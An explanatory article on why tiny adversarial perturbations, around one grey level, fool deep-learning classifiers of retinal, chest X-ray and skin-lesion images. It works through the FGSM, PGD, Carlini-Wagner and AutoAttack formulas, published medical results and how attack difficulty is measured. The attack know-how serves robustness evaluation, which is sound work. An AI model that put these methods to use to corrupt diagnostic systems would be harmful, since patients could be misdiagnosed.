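# Why very small adversarial perturbations defeat deep-learning classifiers of medical images

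## What does it mean to change an image by 1/255?

Deep-learning classifiers of medical images are programs that take a picture of part of the body and assign it one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no finding". Each is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, the parameters, come from training on thousands of labelled images. On some tasks these networks do about as well as specialists. But someone who knows the parameters can compute a change to an image, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network output the wrong label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and on medical images it can be as small as one grey level in 255 at every pixel, or less.

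Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in networks for ordinary pictures, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced the attack to a single line of algebra in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Within five years, researchers had applied it to medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin lesions. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) used chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) used digitised slides of tumour tissue. These image types appear throughout the research.

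### Pixels, scores and gradients

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each number is a whole brightness level from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Ma and colleagues cropped all their images to 224 by 224 pixels and used three channels, even for X-rays, so each image was a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Dividing every number by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where a change of one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004.

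From this list the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Suppose a two-class network gives an X-ray a score of 2 for pneumothorax and 0 for no finding. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the label is pneumothorax.

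The loss measures how badly the network has done on an image whose correct class y is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is L = −log p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the patient has a pneumothorax, the loss in the example is 0.13. If the two scores moved to 0 and 1, the probability of pneumothorax would fall to 0.27, the loss would rise to 1.31 and the predicted label would change.

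The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as classifying a few images. Engineers use the same procedure in training to compute slopes for the network's parameters, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

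### The budget

With no limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace a healthy lung by a diseased one, which would show nothing about the network. So experimenters set a cap. The usual one is on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, the largest change to any single number in the image:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and ε is the budget. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the budget as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change. All 150,528 numbers may increase or decrease at once, each by at most ε.

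The table shows four brightness values, on the 0–255 scale, after an attacker changes each by the full amount the budget allows. The largest budget, 8/255, is common in work on ordinary photographs.

| Original value | Direction | ε = 0.3/255 | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | down | 2.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | up | 100.3 | 101 | 108 |
| 180 | down | 179.7 | 179 | 172 |
| 255 | up | 255 | 255 | 255 |

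In the last column, the value 3 stops at 0 because nothing is darker than black, and 255 cannot rise because it is already the maximum. The fractions in the 0.3/255 column exist only during computation, since an 8-bit file stores whole grey levels. Even the changes in the last column are hard to see. In a blinded test by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, observers began to notice the noise on tissue images only at an ε of 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the network under attack. That is 33 to 48 grey levels if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The noise may be easier to see on smoother images such as X-rays.

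Some studies instead cap the total change, measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 150,528 numbers by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.52 and no cap per number could make that change, or could turn two numbers from black to white (an L2 norm of √2, about 1.41) and leave nearly all the others untouched. The L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. The same shift of one grey level on a 32 by 32 colour thumbnail has an L2 norm of only 0.22. An L-infinity limit means the same thing at every image size, which makes it convenient for comparisons.

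The size of a 1/255 change depends on the scale of the pixel values, which differs between papers and is not always clear. Goodfellow and colleagues use ε = 0.007 in their best-known example, where a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after the attack. That was one grey level on the network's internal scale. Joel and colleagues use 0.004, which is one grey level if their pixels ran from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1 but do not state whether their perturbation budgets refer to that scale. If they do, a budget of 1/255 is half a grey level.

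### From one step to many

All common attacks search the permitted range for an image that the network misclassifies. Most do this by trying to maximize the network's loss.

The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL once and keeps only the sign of each slope. Pixel values with a positive slope go up by ε, and those with a negative slope go down by ε. If three pixel values have slopes of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.0001, they move by +ε, −ε and +ε. Even the value with a slope of 0.0001 moves by the full ε, because the cap applies to each value separately and moving one less would not let another move more.

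For a linear classifier, this single step is the best possible attack. A deep network is only roughly linear, and its slopes change as the image changes, so a direction that raised the loss at first may lower it a few grey levels further on. A larger budget then does little to increase the error rate. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM produced error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels.

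Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore split the step into many small ones and computed the gradient afresh before each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original image and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))]

where α is the size of one small step. The clipping resets any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or beyond black or white, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues moved one grey level at a time, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8/255.

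Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses nearly the same update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))]

The projection Π returns the image to the nearest point in the permitted range, which under an L-infinity budget is the same as BIM's clipping. In practice, PGD differs from BIM by starting from a random point within the budget. For example, a pixel with a value of 100 and a budget of 8 grey levels can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the slope stays positive, steps of 2 raise it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection resets to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106.

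The size and number of steps determine whether an attack can reverse a bad move and still reach the edge of a pixel's allowed range. Ma and colleagues ran BIM for 40 steps of ε/40, so a pixel could reach the edge only by moving in the same direction every time. Their PGD took 20 steps of ε/10, enough to cover the distance from the original value to the edge twice, so it could reverse some moves and still get there. Mądry and colleagues found that extra steps made a measurable difference. They tested a network that had been trained to resist attacks using perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 8 grey levels, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0% and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. Separately, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final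 losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

That turned out to be somewhat optimistic, partly because of the loss. When a network scores the correct class 200 points above the rest, the other classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero too, so PGD stops changing the image, however close the nearest misclassified image is.

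The attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW) avoids this by working on the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class:

f(x′) = max(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ, −κ)

In the X-ray example the margin is 2 − 0 = 2, and the label flips once it drops below zero. The constant κ sets how far past that point the search continues. Because the margin uses raw scores, it still has a usable slope where softmax is flat. In its original L-infinity form, the CW attack searched for the smallest successful change. It penalised every pixel change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each round in which all changes stayed under it. Mądry and colleagues kept only the loss, minimising f with PGD's signed steps inside a fixed budget. Ma and colleagues do the same, so "CW" in their medical results means PGD with the CW loss.

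An attack can still fail because its settings are poor, and the network then looks robust even if it isn't. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that experimenters don't have to choose the settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a rescaled margin. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

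Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One network classified 89.5% of images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD but none under the margin version, which is a good reason not to rely on a single attack. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models.

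The rescaled margin does not work for a network that separates only "malignant" from "benign", because its formula divides by a gap that involves the third- and fourth-highest scores and such a network produces only two scores. Anyone testing such a network has to replace the component that uses this margin or leave it out.

### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW all need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's parameters. An attack that uses those parameters is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden, so the attacker either queries the network and observes its outputs, as Square Attack does, or trains a substitute network and creates perturbations on that. Perturbations made on a substitute are usually less effective against the target. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under 7-step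 PGD with its own gradients, 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy trained without the hardening.

Attackers also differ in what they are after. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two forms of FGSM side by side:

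untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The untargeted step increases the loss for the correct class, while the targeted step reduces the loss for the class the attacker wants. With many classes, a targeted attack can be harder. Among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, for example, turning one breed of sled dog into another is much easier than turning a dog into an aeroplane. Carlini and Wagner needed an average budget of 0.004, about one grey level, for an untargeted attack on an ImageNet network, and 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, to force the label the network rated least likely.

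With two classes the difference disappears. There is only one wrong label, so p_t = 1 − p_y, and the two gradients are

∇L(x, y) = −∇p_y / p_y

−∇L(x, t) = −∇p_y / (1 − p_y)

With two classes, the gradients for untargeted and targeted attacks are both −∇p_y divided by a positive number, so they have the same sign at every pixel. FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they make identical moves whether or not the attacker names a target. The CW margin is also z_y − z_t in either case. Much of the medical work uses two classes. All three networks of Joel and colleagues decide only whether a malignancy is present, and Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on two-class versions of the retinal, chest and skin tasks.

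## How small a change was enough in the experiments on medical images?

Researchers began attacking medical classifiers in 2018, but did not at first look for the smallest perturbation that would work. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three two-class networks to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) serious enough to need a specialist, pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. They ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, about five grey levels if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on retinal photographs, 94.9% on X-rays and 87.6% on skin lesions to 0.00% on all three, and the networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of 100.0%. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of each network reduced accuracy to 0.01%,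 15.1% and 37.9% respectively. Finlayson and colleagues tried no other ε, so their results do not show whether a smaller one would have been enough.

Another experiment from the same year found a much smaller effect. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) attacked three networks that sort photographs of skin lesions into ten classes, using perturbations made with separately trained networks. They don't state a limit on the size of the perturbations, but they report a similarity score of 0.97 to 0.99 between original and altered images, where 1 means identical. The networks' accuracies fell from 71%, 81% and 80% on the original images to 64%, 63% and 56%, averaged over three attacks.

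The choice of attack explains much of this. On MobileNet, the most compact of the three networks, FGSM reduced accuracy to between 21% and 34%, depending on where the perturbation came from, while the other two attacks left it at 66% to 74%. DeepFool, one of those two, moves an image towards one network's nearest class boundary and stops once the image has crossed it, so the image may not reach a second network's boundary if that lies slightly further on. Finlayson and colleagues reported the fall from above 87% to almost 0% that Ma and colleagues later wrongly credited to Paschali and colleagues.

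### One grey level or less

Ma and colleagues varied the budget from 0.2/255 to 5/255. They followed Finlayson and colleagues' procedure to assemble data for the same three tasks. For each task, they took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with two new ones and trained it on the task's images. The training sets contained 75,397 retinal photographs, 53,219 chest X-rays and 18,438 photographs of skin lesions, and the test sets contained 10,644, 8,383 and 533 images respectively. Every attack was white-box and untargeted. The table gives the accuracy that remained, in percent, at a budget of 1/255.

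| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 |
| FGSM | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CW | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The strong attacks, BIM, PGD and CW, brought accuracy below 1% on all three tasks even at budgets under 1/255. The usual measure of attack difficulty is the smallest budget at which nearly all attacks succeed. For each network, that budget is therefore below one grey level, or below half a grey level if the budget refers to pixels from −1 to 1.

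On retinal photographs and X-rays, FGSM alone reversed more than 98% of the correct predictions, so the repeated steps were hardly necessary. On skin lesions, FGSM left about 30% of the correct predictions unchanged. Testing the skin-lesion network with FGSM alone would have made it seem far more robust than it was.

The percentages after an attack appear to be based only on the images that the network had classified correctly beforehand, which on the skin task were 467 of 533. PGD's figure of 0.43% matches two images out of 467, but no whole number of images out of 533. So the network still classified two lesions correctly after PGD, one after BIM, one after CW, and 140 after FGSM.

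### A weak network for chest X-rays

The chest network was a poor classifier, so the attack on it shows less than an attack on a good one would. Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.99% but an AUC of only 61.25%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. Finlayson and colleagues trained the same type of network on X-rays from the same archive and reached an AUC of 93.7% with an accuracy of 94.9%.

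Part of that gap may come from a difference in definition. The published figures make sense if the "AUC" of Ma and colleagues is the average of two rates, the share of diseased images that the network labels correctly and the share of healthy ones. For the skin task, only one set of counts then reproduces all the results before and after the attacks. If benign lesions were the larger class, the network was right about 82 of 135 malignant lesions (60.7%) and 385 of 398 benign ones (96.7%), which average to the printed 78.74%. By the same arithmetic, FGSM reversed 77 of the 82 correct "malignant" labels but only 250 of the 385 correct "benign" labels, so this single-step attack hid cancers more easily than it produced false ones.

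For chest X-rays, the share of clear images the network classified correctly and the share of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it found have to add up to 122.5%. The figures fit a network that was right on about 95 to 98% of the clear X-rays but found only about a quarter of the collapsed lungs. Ma and colleagues do not give the proportions of the two classes, but their results under FGSM imply that pneumothorax made up roughly 1 to 5% of the test images. Always answering "no finding" would then have been about 95 to 99% accurate, compared with the network's 93.99%.

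About 99% of the chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly were clear, so the 0.00% in the chest column mostly reflects false alarms on healthy lungs. It is weak evidence that attacks can hide a collapsed lung, because the network had detected at most about a hundred such cases.

The retinal result is more solid. By the same arithmetic, the retinal network detected about two thirds of the patients with serious retinopathy and correctly classified about 96% of the others. Its accuracy was 91%, well above the roughly 82% it would have reached by always giving the same answer. PGD at 1/255 reversed all of its roughly 9,700 correct predictions. The accuracy of the better chest network of Finlayson and colleagues also fell to 0.00%, although with a larger perturbation budget.

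### A third of a grey level, and more classes

Ma and colleagues also trained chest networks with three classes (no finding, pneumothorax and mass) and with four (the same plus nodule, a smaller spot on the lung). At 1/255, all the strong attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0.00%. At 0.3/255, less than a third of a grey level, the three chest networks had the following remaining accuracies, in percent.

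| Attack | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99 | 90.01 | 84.26 |
| FGSM | 16.26 | 10.07 | 3.01 |
| BIM | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| CW | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.17 |

PGD succeeded on more than 99% of images in every column. CW on three classes and BIM on two classes both fell short of 99% at this budget. BIM's success rate was 98.4%, although Ma and colleagues write that CW on three classes was the only strong attack below 99%.

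They conclude that more classes make a network easier to attack. Each extra class does give an untargeted attack one more wrong label to reach. The FGSM row supports the conclusion best, falling from 16.26% to 3.01%. For the strong attacks, the differences are mostly fractions of a percentage point, and the CW result for three classes does not follow the trend. Each column also comes from a single, separately trained network, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training.

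### Less extreme results in a later survey

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, ran similar white-box attacks and found networks that took larger changes to fool. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, on retinal photographs from the Messidor archive and on skin-lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also supplied Ma and colleagues' skin images. The table gives the accuracy of their two-class networks as a percentage of all test images.

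| Budget | Retina, PGD | Retina, AutoAttack | Skin, PGD | Skin, CW | Skin, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.3 | 71.3 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 1/255 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 38.4 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 2/255 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| 4/255 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Dividing these numbers by the clean accuracy makes them comparable with those of Ma and colleagues. At 1/255, PGD left 30% of the correct retinal predictions and 59% of the correct skin predictions intact, whereas Ma and colleagues had found 0.00% and 0.43%. The gap is even wider if Ma and colleagues' budgets refer to the scale from −1 to 1.

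Weaknesses in the attack account for part of the gap. Dong and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps and moved each pixel by 1/255 per step at every budget. When the budget is 1/255, a single step takes a pixel from its original value to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack cannot make finer adjustments. Ma and colleagues used steps a tenth the size of the budget. AutoAttack, which shrinks its steps as it runs, reduced accuracy on retinal photographs to 12.8%, compared with 21.3% for PGD. Even Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 13.3%.

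PGD also failed on skin lesions at the other end of the table, where the network's accuracy under attack rose from 12.5% at 4/255 to 12.8% at 8/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best possible attack can never rise with the budget. PGD must therefore have missed some perturbations. CW and AutoAttack found most of them and reduced accuracy to 2.1% and 1.6%, so the 12.8% makes the skin network look more robust than it was.

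However, better attacks do not eliminate the gap at 1/255. With AutoAttack at that budget, 18% of the correct retinal predictions and 57% of the correct skin predictions stayed correct. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the networks and their training. Dong and colleagues trained on 960 retinal photographs, while Ma and colleagues used more than 75,000. The skin archive used by Dong and colleagues held 2,750 images in total, and their networks were also much less accurate before any attack.

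A less accurate network may be harder to attack because its scores respond weakly to changes in the pixels. The change needed to fool a network depends on the size of the correct class's lead and on how fast that lead shrinks per grey level. A network that has learned little from its training images may give the correct class only a small lead, which makes an attack easier, but the weak response of its scores can more than offset this.

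An older experiment on images from the same two archives suggests that the archive alone is not responsible. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a melanoma network with a clean accuracy of 87.5% and a retinal network with 89.0%. One step of PGD at 2/255 reduced these to 10.8% and 19.0%, and four steps at 4/255 reduced both to 0.0%. After the single step, the melanoma network kept about 12% of its correct predictions and the retinal network kept 21%. After FGSM, also at 2/255, the two-class skin network of Dong and colleagues kept 58%. Their retinal network for several grades of disease, the fairer match for Xu and colleagues' retinal network, kept 28%. The results of the two experiments are therefore roughly similar for the retina but differ widely for skin.

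The number of classes matters here too, and more clearly than in the chest experiments. When Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on all three classes of skin lesion, PGD at 1/255 cut accuracy from 60.0% to 8.9%. The network kept only 15% of its correct predictions, compared with 59% for the two-class network. On retinopathy, the network trained on four grades kept 25%, only slightly less than the 30% kept by the two-class network.

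They also attacked a network that checks chest X-rays for 14 diseases at once. PGD at 1/255, or one grey level, lowered its AUC from 71.0% to 23.3%, and PGD at 8/255 lowered it to 11.7%. An AUC that far below 50% means that images with a disease mostly scored lower than images without it.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

A change of one grey level (1/255) was also enough to defeat BioMedCLIP, a newer type of model that has no fixed list of outputs. BioMedCLIP is a vision-language model, which labels an image by comparing it with short written descriptions, so a user can change the possible labels without retraining it. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ten steps of PGD at 1/255 reduced the model's average accuracy on a set of medical benchmarks to nearly 0%. Its accuracy was probably not very high before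 the attack, because it classified only 44.63% of clean images correctly with the paper's defence in place, and the paper says the defence maintained clean accuracy.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, found a less complete failure. Their network uses CT scans of a plastic test object to estimate, on a four-point scale, how confident a human viewer would be of seeing a faint cylinder inside it. Medical physicists can use such estimates to choose a low radiation dose that still gives usable images. The success rate of a single-step attack rose steeply for ε between 0.002 and 0.05 and reached about 75%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that range is equivalent to about half a grey level to 13 grey levels out of 256.

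Balli and colleagues also tried the L2 form of the CW attack, which does not cap the change to each pixel. It succeeded on 52% of images. An attack without a cap should in principle succeed on almost any image, so the low rate probably reflects trouble with the attack more than robustness in the network. The network produces one continuous number, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores to apply CW, and that conversion may have spoiled the gradient. Their capped attack took only one step, so the experiment does not show how small a perturbation a stronger attack would need.

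The same caution applies to *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), which describes a single-step attack on DenseNet-121. On 150 images, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.2 to 69.8%) at ε = 0.021, about five grey levels. At ε = 0.107, about 27 grey levels, it was still 52.0%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. These results may make the classifier look more robust than it is, because a single-step attack can be much weaker than an iterative one. The skin network of Ma and colleagues kept 30% of its correct predictions under the single-step attack FGSM, at a budget where the iterative attack PGD left only two of 467 images correctly classified.

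The experiments agree better under multi-step white-box attacks with a cap per pixel. In those that report accuracy for undefended networks, a budget of 1/255 reversed at least 40% of the correct predictions and often all of them, and 4/255 reversed at least 80%. The low end of both ranges comes from the two-class skin network of Dong and colleagues. These experiments are not fully independent, though, because Finlayson, Ma, Xu, Dong and their colleagues all took their skin lesions from the ISIC archive and their chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. Their retinal photographs came from just two archives. The results show that very small budgets can be enough on these collections, but the exact budget depends heavily on the network and on how well the attack is run.

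## How is the difficulty of an attack measured?

To compare networks, researchers need to reduce a table of accuracies to a single number. Ma and colleagues use the attack difficulty, the smallest perturbation budget at which most attacks (for example, "more than 99%") succeed. A lower value means an easier attack.

### A radius for each image

Every correctly classified image has a robustness radius, the smallest L-infinity change that makes the network wrong. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, define it as

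R(f, x) = inf { ‖x̃ − x‖∞ : f(x̃) ≠ y }

Here f is the network, x the original image, y its correct label and x̃ any altered image. The symbol inf means the lower limit of the distances in the brackets. If the smallest change that flips an X-ray's label is 0.4 grey levels, the radius is 0.4/255.

A perfect attack with budget ε would succeed on exactly those images whose radius is ε or less. Its success rate would be

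S(ε) = (correctly classified images with R ≤ ε) / (all correctly classified images)

The success rate never falls as the budget grows. The budget at which it reaches 99% is the 99th percentile of the radii, so Ma and colleagues' measure of attack difficulty estimates that percentile. Other researchers report the median radius instead, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*.

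The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders because the median describes a typical image and the 99th percentile describes the images that are hardest to attack. Suppose two networks each classify 100 X-rays correctly. For the first network, 98 of the X-rays have a radius of 0.2/255 and two have a radius of 6/255. For the second, all 100 have a radius of 1/255. The first network is five times easier to attack by the median (0.2/255 against 1/255) but six times harder by the 99th percentile (6/255 against 1/255), because the two X-rays with the larger radius determine that percentile.

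Results were similar for the two-class skin network of Dong and colleagues. AutoAttack reversed 43% of its correct predictions at 1/255 and 66% at 2/255, so the median radius was at most 2/255. Even at 8/255, AutoAttack had not reached the 99% mark, because about 2.5% of the correct predictions remained unchanged.

The 99th percentile also depends on very few images when the test set is small. The skin network of Ma and colleagues classified 467 lesions correctly, so an attack with a success rate above 99% can fail on at most four of them. PGD at 1/255 failed on two, and three more failures would have pushed the measured difficulty above 1/255. The retinal network classified about 9,700 images correctly, so an attack could fail on about 97 of them at the same threshold, and a few unusual images would have affected the result much less.

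### One chest network, three difficulties

The two-class chest network of Ma and colleagues, which classified 93.99% of unaltered images correctly, shows how much the measured difficulty depends on the attack. The table gives the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under each attack and the difficulty calculated from that share.

| Attack | Budget | Left correct | Success rate | Measured difficulty |
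|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3/255 | 0.56% | 99.4% | 0.3/255 or less |
| BIM | 0.3/255 | 1.60% | 98.4% | above 0.3/255, at most 1/255 |
| FGSM | 1/255 | 1.90% | 98.1% | above 1/255 |

BIM's upper limit is 1/255 because the network classified no images correctly after a BIM attack at that budget. If the accuracies after an attack cover all test images, not just those the network had originally classified correctly, dividing by the clean accuracy gives success rates of 99.4%, 98.3% and 98.0%, and the last column stays the same.

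All three rows used the same network and X-rays, so the true radii were also the same. The network classified about 7,880 X-rays correctly before the attack. With perturbations limited to 0.3/255, it still classified roughly 44 of them correctly under PGD and 126 under BIM. At least 82 of those 126 must therefore have had a radius of 0.3/255 or less, because PGD found successful perturbations for them within the same limit that BIM had.

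A successful attack proves that an image's radius is no larger than the change it made, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the radius is larger than the changes it tried, since a better search might have succeeded. An attack can therefore give only an upper bound on the radius. The "Above 1/255" in the FGSM row reflects the limits of FGSM, since PGD had already shown that the true 99th percentile was no more than 0.3/255.

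A lower bound would require a proof that covers every possible change within the budget. Konz and Mazurowski note that robustness radii are very hard to estimate for real networks, so they measured how much FGSM raised the average loss instead. This is quick to compute, but it doesn't measure the radius, because the loss can rise without the label changing. For example, if an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60 in a two-class task, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 but the label stays the same.

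### What distorts the number

Most measurement mistakes make an attack look harder than it is. The simplest mistake is using too few steps. Cinà and colleagues tested FGSM, which takes only one step, on five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences. They let the budget grow as large as necessary, but FGSM still succeeded on only 97.6% of images. A complete search would succeed every time, because an attacker with no limit on the budget could swap any image for one from another class. Since FGSM never reached 99%, it can't be used to measure the budget needed for 99% success on those networks.

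The precision of the measurement also depends on the spacing of the budgets tested. On the two-class retinal network of Dong and colleagues, AutoAttack succeeded on about 95% of the correct predictions at 2/255 and on all of them at 4/255, the next budget tested. The 99% mark lies somewhere between the two, so these tests could not distinguish a network whose mark is 2.1/255 from one whose mark is 3.9/255. With PGD, the mark was between 4/255 and 8/255. The lowest budget tested can also be too high. This may have happened in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), where success rates hardly changed between 2/255 and 32/255, although those rates also counted images that the network would have misclassified without any attack.

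Counting images that the network already misclassifies makes an attack look easier than it is, whereas the usual error makes it look harder. An attack on a network with a clean accuracy of 70% would have a "success rate" of 30% even at a perturbation budget of zero. The radii and success rates here therefore refer only to images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

Misleading gradients are harder to spot. A gradient describes how the loss changes only very close to the current image. Suppose brightening a patch of an X-ray by half a grey level raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.2, while brightening it by a full grey level lowers the margin to −0.3 and flips the label. At the starting point, the gradient points towards darkening the patch, so an attack that follows it may never find the brightening that flips the label.

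In some networks the gradients carry almost no useful information, which is called gradient masking. For example, a network might first round every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet a slightly larger change can still flip the label. PGD gets stuck on such a network, so the network's accuracy under attack looks excellent. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, add two other reasons why gradient attacks fail: poor settings, and local optima, where every small step makes the attack worse although a better solution exists further away.

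Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. If it beats PGD, which does use them, PGD has missed some adversarial examples. This happened on the retinal network of Dong and colleagues, though the coarse steps of their PGD may be the cause. Another warning sign is accuracy that rises with the perturbation budget, as it did on their skin network under PGD. Gupta and colleagues also check attack runs for known faults with a software package called Indicators of Attack Failure.

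Finally, the same ε can stand for different changes in brightness. The conversion is

grey levels = 255 × ε / (white − black)

where white and black are the values that the pixel scale gives to these two extremes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3/255 is 0.3 grey levels. On the scale from −1 to 1 that Ma and colleagues used for their images, it is 0.15. Their attacks used gradients with respect to the network's input, which suggests that ε refers to that scale too, but writing a budget as a fraction of 255 is customary for pixels from 0 to 1. The uncertainty makes no difference when comparing their own medical networks with each other, since all of them used the same scale, but a comparison with another paper could be wrong by a factor of two.

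8-bit files store only whole grey levels, so the smallest possible radius between 8-bit images is one grey level, or 1/255 of the full intensity range. A difficulty below 1/255 therefore applies only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD and the other fixed-budget attacks test one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack looks for the radius itself. It tries to solve the problem

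minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

where δ is the perturbation and every pixel value has to stay between black and white. Gradient descent cannot handle the condition on the label directly, because a label either changes or doesn't, and there is no slope to follow in between. The original CW attack got round this by working on the margin and gradually tightening a threshold on the size of the changes.

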